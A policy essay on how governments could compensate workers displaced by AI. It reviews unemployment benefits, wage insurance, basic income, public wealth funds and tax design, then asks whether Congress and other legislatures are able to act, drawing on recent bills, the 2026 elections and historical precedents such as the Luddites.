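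*An AI Disruption Plan*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, also proposes a national minimum benefit. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with a union. Denmark and Sweden, where laid-off workers lose least, have unemployment funds with close ties to unions. Those countries differ from the others in many ways, so their example mainly shows that the arrangement can work.

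Ioana Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* (2025) proposes matching aid to how long the job losses last. If AI causes a short rise in unemployment, she would rely on longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness becomes widespread and permanent, she would shift to an income guarantee and put less effort into getting people back to work. This is sensible because nobody knows which will happen, but officials, like the Federal Reserve, would find it hard to tell temporary job losses from lasting ones.

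### Whether benefits keep people out of work

Matt Bruenig, who runs the left-wing People's Policy Project, argues that the tools of an ordinary welfare state are enough at any level of unemployment. About half of Americans have no job at any given time, mostly because they are children, retired, disabled, studying or caring for someone. Welfare states exist to give such people an income, and more unemployed people would add to a large group they already support.

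The employment figures support Bruenig up to a point. About 163 million of some 343 million people in the United States work, so there are 1.1 people without a job for each person with one. At 20 percent unemployment, the top of Amodei's range, the ratio would be about 1.5. If machines had taken over the lost work, the country would produce as much as before and could afford to support the people without jobs. But the United States lacks some of the benefits Bruenig has in mind. Germany pays a basic, means-tested benefit for as long as someone out of work needs it, while most American states stop paying unemployment benefits after 26 weeks and pay none to people without a work record.

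Solon and Gramm (2026), in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, draw the opposite conclusion. Phil Gramm is a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon is at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. They argue that earlier programmes did little for displaced workers, raised costs for everyone else and could now "idle millions of workers". In their view, Americans are prosperous partly because workers and capital move quickly to better uses. They note that about 5.1 million workers a month have left or lost their jobs since 2000, while employers have filled slightly more jobs than that. But only about 2 million of those monthly departures were layoffs, and someone who quits for a better job doesn't face Ruth's problem.

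Benefits do lengthen unemployment somewhat. When Missouri suddenly cut the maximum from 73 to 57 weeks in 2011, people who had just missed the longer benefits went back to work sooner. Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas estimated that each week of benefits removed shortened unemployment by about a quarter of a week. At that rate, doubling Ruth's 26 weeks to 52 would keep the average claimant out of work about six weeks longer.

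Other studies find smaller effects. Equitable Growth cites Californian records from 2000 to 2020 showing that benefits did little to discourage work. In 2020 Congress added $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefit, so many people received more than they had earned in their jobs. Peter Ganong and colleagues found that this made people only slightly less likely to find work. Some of the extra time people spend looking for work is also useful. After North Carolina cut the size and length of its benefits in 2013, people ended up in jobs that paid less and suited them less well.

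When jobs are scarce, a person who searches less may leave a vacancy for someone else. Austria gave older workers in certain regions up to four years of unemployment benefits. Rafael Lalive, Camille Landais and Josef Zweimüller found that those workers stayed unemployed longer, but others in the same regions who didn't qualify found work faster. The European comparison also counts against Solon and Gramm. Denmark and Sweden have some of the most generous welfare states of the seven countries, and their laid-off workers were the most likely to be working five years later. Both countries also press unemployed people to search and train, and American states would have to pay for similar programs if they wanted to copy the result.

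The evidence supports a modest version of Solon and Gramm's claim about benefits and contradicts most of what they say about training and wage insurance. But the studies cover periods when most people could eventually find a job, so they can't show how people would behave if AI made that impossible.

### A universal income or a share of the companies

At $1,000 a month for each of about 270 million adults, a universal basic income would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects. Ruth would get $12,000, as would the manager who dismissed her. The next table compares yearly costs if a million people lost jobs like hers:

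| Measure | What it insures against | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A full year of benefits at Ohio's rate | Having no job | $31 billion if none of them finds work |
| Wage insurance on the 2001 terms | A lower wage in a new job | $8 billion if all of them take jobs like Ruth's |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | Low income for any reason | $3.2 trillion however many lose work |

The basic income would reach freelancers and graduates whom the other measures miss, and nobody would have to prove why they had lost a job. But $12,000 a year would replace less than a fifth of Ruth's old pay. For a given budget, a government can do far more for people who lose their jobs if it pays only them. Sperling objects that Silicon Valley promoted basic income as a way to live with permanently higher joblessness instead of preventing it.

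Trials suggest that unconditional money reduces work only a little. In a 2024 OpenResearch study, a thousand people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois got $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that got $50 a month. A payment people expected for life might have a larger effect. Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Marinescu found no fall in total employment there, although more people worked part-time.

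Several politicians want a national version of Alaska's fund that would own part of the AI industry. Unlike the other measures, such a fund would insure against a fall in the share of national income that goes to workers. The dividend would grow if AI companies took over more of the economy, and if AI disappointed investors, the public would need less help. But the fund would have to be very large to pay much. With $1 trillion of shares earning 4 percent a year, it could pay each adult about $150 a year. To pay $12,000, it would need about $81 trillion, more than the value of the whole US stock market at the end of 2025.

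A fund could start small and reinvest its earnings. In Wossnig's simulation of an automated economy, governments that taxed enough eventually ran surpluses and built up such a fund. An income tax that paid for a basic income hardly changed who owned the machines, because people who spend their basic income don't become owners. On a scale from 0 (everyone has the same wealth) to 1 (one person has all of it), inequality stayed near 0.63 under the income tax but fell to about 0.15 under a wealth tax. The size of that fall depends on the model's assumptions.

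### Paying for it when wages shrink

All these measures need revenue, and about five-sixths of federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. If AI moved income from workers to the owners of machines, the government would collect less from each dollar of national income just as more people needed help.

Suppose an economy has an income of 100. Workers receive 60 and pay 25 percent of it in tax, and owners receive 40 and pay 10 percent, so the government collects 19. AI then raises total income to 120 but cuts workers' share to 40 percent, so workers receive 48 and owners 72. At the old rates the government still collects about 19, but workers' take-home pay has fallen from 45 to 36. To make up that loss and keep its other spending unchanged, the government would have to raise the tax on owners to about 22 percent. Owners would then keep 56, compared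 with 36 before AI.

In this case the country can easily afford to compensate workers, and the owners still gain substantially. If AI had shifted income to owners without raising the total, compensating workers would require a 40 percent tax on owners, who would gain nothing. Compensation is therefore hardest to pay for when automation saves little, which is also when automation harms workers most. The example assumes that owners do not invest less or move their wealth abroad when their taxes rise.

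In Wossnig's model, a universal income without enough tax to fund it makes government debt grow faster than the economy, whoever owns the machines. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) study how several combinations of faster growth, job loss and a larger share of income going to capital would affect US federal debt. Because AI's effects are so uncertain, they see particular value in policies that would work under any of these combinations. Automatic benefits fit that description because they cost little if few people lose their jobs.

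Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect the best source of revenue to change in two stages. In the first, while people still buy most of what the economy produces, they favour taxing consumption. Such a tax applies to whatever people spend, whether they earned it from wages or from owning machines, and it doesn't penalize firms for investing. The United States has no national sales tax or value-added tax, so Congress would have to create one. Machine owners who save most of their income would put off paying the tax, and poorer people, who spend nearly all of theirs, would need a rebate or larger benefits to come out ahead.

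In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the output and use much of it to build more computers and power stations. People's spending is then a small part of the economy, so taxing it raises too little. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems themselves. They compare setting the rate to managing a forest, where cutting more this year leaves less to grow. The best rate therefore depends on how much people value income now over income later. A worker who has just lost her job would probably want a higher rate now than the owner of a data centre would.

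## Whether legislatures are able to choose

Most measures that could help workers like Ruth, the claims clerk, need a vote that may never happen. A determinist can accept that Congress has the power to change who loses work and income, but argue that the losses are still inevitable in practice if anyone who knows Congress can predict that it won't use that power.

Legislatures' poor record so far is not enough to support this objection. Suppose Congress has a 10 percent chance each year of passing a substantial law for displaced workers. It would then have about a 65 percent chance of passing at least one within ten years. At 1 percent a year, the ten-year chance would be about 10 percent. These figures assume that each year's chance is independent of the others. If the same obstacle stops the same bill every time, waiting longer helps less. The objection therefore depends on why legislators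 have done so little and whether those reasons will last.

### The record of Congress

*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a paper by the AI governance research group GovAI, covers six bills that members of Congress introduced between March 15, 2025 and March 15, 2026 to assess or address AI's effects on jobs. The bills' main aims are to collect better data and support training. GovAI thinks a fuller response would also strengthen unemployment insurance and plan for drastic changes in the labour market.

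One of the six, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make companies and federal agencies report how AI affects their staffing. Built In, a technology news site, discussed whether President Trump might block even this bill, and wrote that blocking it could look like siding with big technology companies against workers.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act has sponsors from both parties. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), it would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department, and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. It would also give the National Science Foundation $6 million over five years to award prizes for accurate forecasts of AI's effects on the labour market, as Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) reported.

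GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing layoff notices whether automation was a reason for the layoffs, and hardly any said yes in the first year. Ruth's insurer could truthfully say it was reorganizing its claims department. GovAI also asks whether training pilots, grants and tax credits could grow quickly enough if AI's effects came faster than those of earlier technologies.

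Members of Congress have proposed more since March 2026. Casar's token tax would pay for public jobs, and Wyden's bill would lengthen unemployment benefits. Blake lists Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, among the sponsors of Wyden's bill. A bipartisan 269-page draft from two House members includes rules on layoffs and on how employers treat workers who raise concerns about AI, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. But many of the recent bills are still about training, as CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* noted in October.

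None of GovAI's six bills seems to have become law by early December 2026, but Congress has passed other laws that affect automation. The 2025 tax act made buying equipment and software cheaper. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a bipartisan law to speed up energy projects, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026). That law isn't about AI and work but will probably make it easier to supply data centres with electricity. Congress can still pass major laws, and so far those laws have done more to help companies adopt AI than to help the people AI displaces.

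### A forecast from ChatGPT

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), which Senator Bernie Sanders commissioned from the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years, including 89 percent of fast-food and counter jobs, 64 percent of accountants' jobs and 47 percent of truck drivers' jobs. The staff reached these figures by asking ChatGPT to analyse the federal government's descriptions of jobs across the economy and predict which tasks the technology could perform.

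That would be about three-fifths of all current American jobs. But the estimate is about what machines might be able to do, which is only the first step towards job loss. ChatGPT predicted, for example, that 40 percent of registered nurses' jobs would go. A nurse's job description doesn't show how much a machine that can turn a patient over in bed would cost, or whether patients would accept one. The staff acknowledged that the analysis has "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and called the result one potential future.

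They also wrote that "there is nothing inevitable about the impact of technology" and proposed about twenty measures, including a robot tax, stronger unions and a rule that workers elect at least 45 percent of directors at large companies. Some proposals could work against each other. A 32-hour week with no loss of pay would raise Ruth's hourly wage from $30 to $37.50, and the cost of having her check a form from $5 to $6.25. An insurer that had turned down a program costing $5.50 a form would now buy it.

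The staff also cited a study of the tax code by Acemoglu and colleagues to argue that ending fast tax deductions for equipment would raise employment. But that study estimated that earlier cuts in capital taxes had slightly raised employment.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed banning the most capable AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new federal agency had written safety rules and started reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

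The first part of this definition is much broader than the usual one, which requires AI far more capable than any person. It would cover AI that could do most office work about as well as people. Depending on how officials interpreted "a broad range", it might cover some systems that companies already sell. The bill would limit future job losses more than its name suggests, although a program that only checks insurance claims would probably remain legal.

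Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress whose members had struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. Like Casar's token tax, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### What legislators in 33 countries propose

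Like the United States, many other countries talk more about using AI than about paying for its effects. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches that members of 33 national parliaments made between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched the speeches for words related to AI and automation in many languages and found 19,411 that contained them. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that connected the technology to work. It also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted governments to do.

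Chueri and Törnberg gave the model the text of each speech but not the speaker's party, then compared its answers with those of human readers. On the main test of 538 speeches, its answers matched the lead human reader's 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work, and somewhat less often on what the speaker was proposing.

The next table shows each kind of proposal's share of all the proposals mentioned, and the most common topic within each kind.

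| Proposal | Share of mentions | Most common topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promoting adoption and investment | 55.2% | Economic growth and national investment |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and the media |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling employees |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Income support |

Legislators proposed protecting jobs even less often than the share for restriction suggests. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2 percent of the restriction category, or about 6 percent of all proposals. More than half of what legislators said about AI as a threat to work concerned job displacement and lost income, but they seldom proposed replacing that income.

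The parties differed more over whether AI was a threat than in how often they discussed it. Among speeches with a clear view, radical-left speakers described AI as a threat to work in about nine in ten, while conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right speakers described it as an opportunity in 80 to 86 percent. Social democrats described it as a threat and as an opportunity about equally often, but on balance favoured promoting its adoption. Greens were more worried, and were evenly divided between promoting and restricting it. Training was about equally popular in every party group.

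Earlier research found that workers whose jobs could be automated were more likely to support radical-right parties. Those parties could have campaigned against automation, but in parliament they mostly talked about AI the way other right-wing parties did. Governing parties favoured adopting AI somewhat more than opposition parties did.

The study covers speeches rather than laws, and a party can call for training without funding it. It also covers only full debates in lower houses or single-chamber parliaments, so the American figures omit the Senate, where Sanders, Wyden and the sponsors of the PREPARE Act sit. The low figure for compensation may partly reflect existing benefits. Danish legislators have less reason than Americans to demand income support for laid-off workers. The figure may also be low because, as Chueri and Törnberg suggest, AI has not yet harmed enough people to form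 a stable political group. If so, legislators may talk more about compensation as layoffs increase.

Speeches about AI and work have also increased quickly, from roughly 0.2 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 0.6 percent in early 2026. The study is good evidence that most parties currently want to encourage AI, but it gives little reason to think they are unable to do anything else.

### Parliament and the Luddites

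British legislators faced a similar choice two centuries ago and let employers use the machines. Tudor laws still protected English woollen workers by banning the gig mill, a machine for raising the fibres on cloth before shearing, and limiting how many looms a clothier could own. Employers often ignored these laws, so in 1802 and 1803 workers paid lawyers to have them enforced. Parliament suspended the laws in 1803, renewed the suspension each year, and repealed them in 1809.

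In 1811, stocking knitters around Nottingham began breaking the frames of employers who cut pay or made shoddy goods, acting in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The next year croppers, the skilled men who sheared woollen cloth, attacked mills in Yorkshire because machines were taking over their work. Parliament made breaking a stocking frame punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the affected counties. The knitters also sought a bill to regulate their trade, which the House of Commons passed that year but the House of Lords rejected. Within a generation, machines had replaced nearly all the croppers.

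This history supports the determinists' prediction about how legislators behave, but it counts against the idea that the law was irrelevant. Clothiers campaigned for years to have the old laws repealed, which would have made little sense if the laws couldn't affect them. Keeping the laws might only have slowed the adoption of the machines, since some mills were already using them illegally. But a delay of twenty years would have let many croppers finish their working lives in the trade.

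The croppers also had less influence than workers have today. Only a few percent of the British population could vote, and laws against trade unions made it risky to organize. Members of Parliament could ignore the people the machines displaced without losing an election. Ruth and her colleagues can vote, so members of Congress who ignore them risk losing their seats.

### Uncertainty and divided interests

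The six bills suggest that many legislators want to know more before they act. At a Senate hearing on the PREPARE Act in July 2026, witnesses mostly played down the risk of mass unemployment. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organization in Indianapolis, thought the greater danger was the loss of entry-level jobs, where people gain experience. Without evidence of large job losses, legislators can reasonably worry about wasting money on a problem that never arises.

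Uncertainty about job losses from AI should become less of an obstacle as evidence accumulates, unless the losses remain hard to attribute to AI. It is also a better reason to postpone a high tax or a ban than to postpone better unemployment benefits, which cost little if few people need them.

Gridlock in Congress is a persistent obstacle to AI legislation. A bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. Nearly two years later, the Economic Policy Institute complained that the Senate had not considered comprehensive AI legislation. Senate rules make it hard to pass a contested bill, and the pattern of job losses may make it harder. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, notes that AI job losses are spread out, unlike the factory closures that devastated parts of the Midwest. If 100,000 clerks lost their jobs evenly across the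 country, each House member would have about 230 of them in a district of nearly 800,000 people. The closure of one plant with 5,000 workers would get far more attention from its representative.

The energy law shows that the parties can sometimes overcome gridlock. It offered something to both parties, and the PREPARE Act has sponsors from both. Republicans and Democrats may find it easier to agree on measuring job losses than on who should pay for them.

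### Money in elections

The AI industry has also tried to influence who writes the laws, partly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

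Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, held similar views on AI and had also campaigned on AI safety.

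The networks then largely avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from election records that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

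These defeats don't prove that the money had no effect. Democrats did well almost everywhere, so Graham might have lost anyway. Donations to candidates in safe seats can also give a company access to people who are certain to be in Congress. And a legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, which voting records wouldn't show.

The money may matter less for workers than you might expect from these sums, because the two networks mainly disagree about the safety of AI and who should regulate it. AI companies would have more reason to fight a tax on AI usage, which would affect them directly, than longer unemployment benefits, which wouldn't require them to change their products.

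### Rivalry with China

Competition with China gives legislators another reason not to slow AI down. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a broad AI bill in 2026, partly to ensure that the United States "wins the global race for AI supremacy", in the words of the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources. The argument is common elsewhere. In the 33 parliaments, competitiveness and innovation made up 37.8 percent of what legislators said about AI as an opportunity.

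Rivalry between countries is a serious obstacle to a ban or a long pause. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Rivalry is a much weaker reason to oppose helping displaced workers. Chinese AI companies gain nothing if Ohio pays a laid-off worker for a few more months while she looks for a job. A legislator who wants firms to adopt AI quickly might even favour such payments, since workers who feel secure have less reason to resist it.

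### What the November 2026 elections changed

Most Americans already want the government to do more about AI, at least in general terms. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that Garekar cites, nearly two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Republicans and Democrats. About 63 percent of respondents to an *Economist*/YouGov poll reported by PYMNTS expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. But people who agree that AI threatens jobs may disagree about whether to tax companies, ban products or pay for training.

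In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Data centres are unpopular partly because of noise and electricity bills, so these votes are only indirect evidence of voters' views on job loss. But they show that voters can defeat a well-funded industry when the question is simple and local.

On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Franzen reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026) that, by an early count, the party had taken at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. Chow argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that anger over data centres had helped the Democrats. Hashim thought, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), that AI had influenced some local races but had not decided most people's votes.

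Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing of the most powerful models. Writing the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. But such a law would address dangerous AI models and do little for an insurance clerk whose employer uses an ordinary program.

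Trump can still veto any bill, as *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) points out. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with Hashim's highest numbers, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A bill passed through reconciliation avoids the filibuster, but the president can still veto it.

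The new majority will have other ways to pressure the president. Democrats will control the committees, which can demand documents and testimony from AI companies and employers. Congress also has to pass spending bills every year to keep the government open, so Democrats could add longer unemployment benefits to one of them and make Trump choose between signing it and risking a shutdown. The elections have made a law for displaced workers more likely, but one that Trump strongly opposes would still probably have to wait until at least 2029.

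### The 2020 expansion of unemployment benefits

Congress has overcome similar divisions quickly in an emergency. After the pandemic closed much of the economy in March 2020, it added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. The Senate passed the relief bill 96 to 0 on March 25. Republicans controlled the Senate, Democrats controlled the House, and Trump signed it. Congress had added $25 a week in the recession that began in 2007, so a prediction based on that record in February 2020 would have been badly wrong.

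The law also covered freelancers and gig workers and gave people more weeks of benefits. If Ruth had lost her job that April, she would have received $600 a week from Ohio and another $600 from the federal government, which together equalled her old wage. Congress chose a flat amount partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a different supplement for each worker.

The parties had agreed to create the $600 payments but couldn't agree to extend them, so the payments ended in July 2020. Congress later revived them at $300, but all the federal pandemic benefits had expired by September 2021. Most freelancers again had no unemployment insurance, and the remaining benefits were much the same as before the pandemic. An emergency can lead Congress to spend heavily without fixing the permanent system.

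In March 2020, more than three million people applied for unemployment benefits in a single week, and they were clearly not to blame for losing their jobs. AI may not cause a similar emergency if employers replace workers gradually.

The 2020 law is therefore better evidence that Congress might replace lost income than that it might prevent displacement. Congress can pay Ruth within weeks of her dismissal if enough members want to. But to protect her job, a tax or limit on replacing workers has to be in force before her insurer decides to buy the program. Once the insurer has dismissed its clerks and reorganized the department around software, a new law would be unlikely to bring their jobs back.
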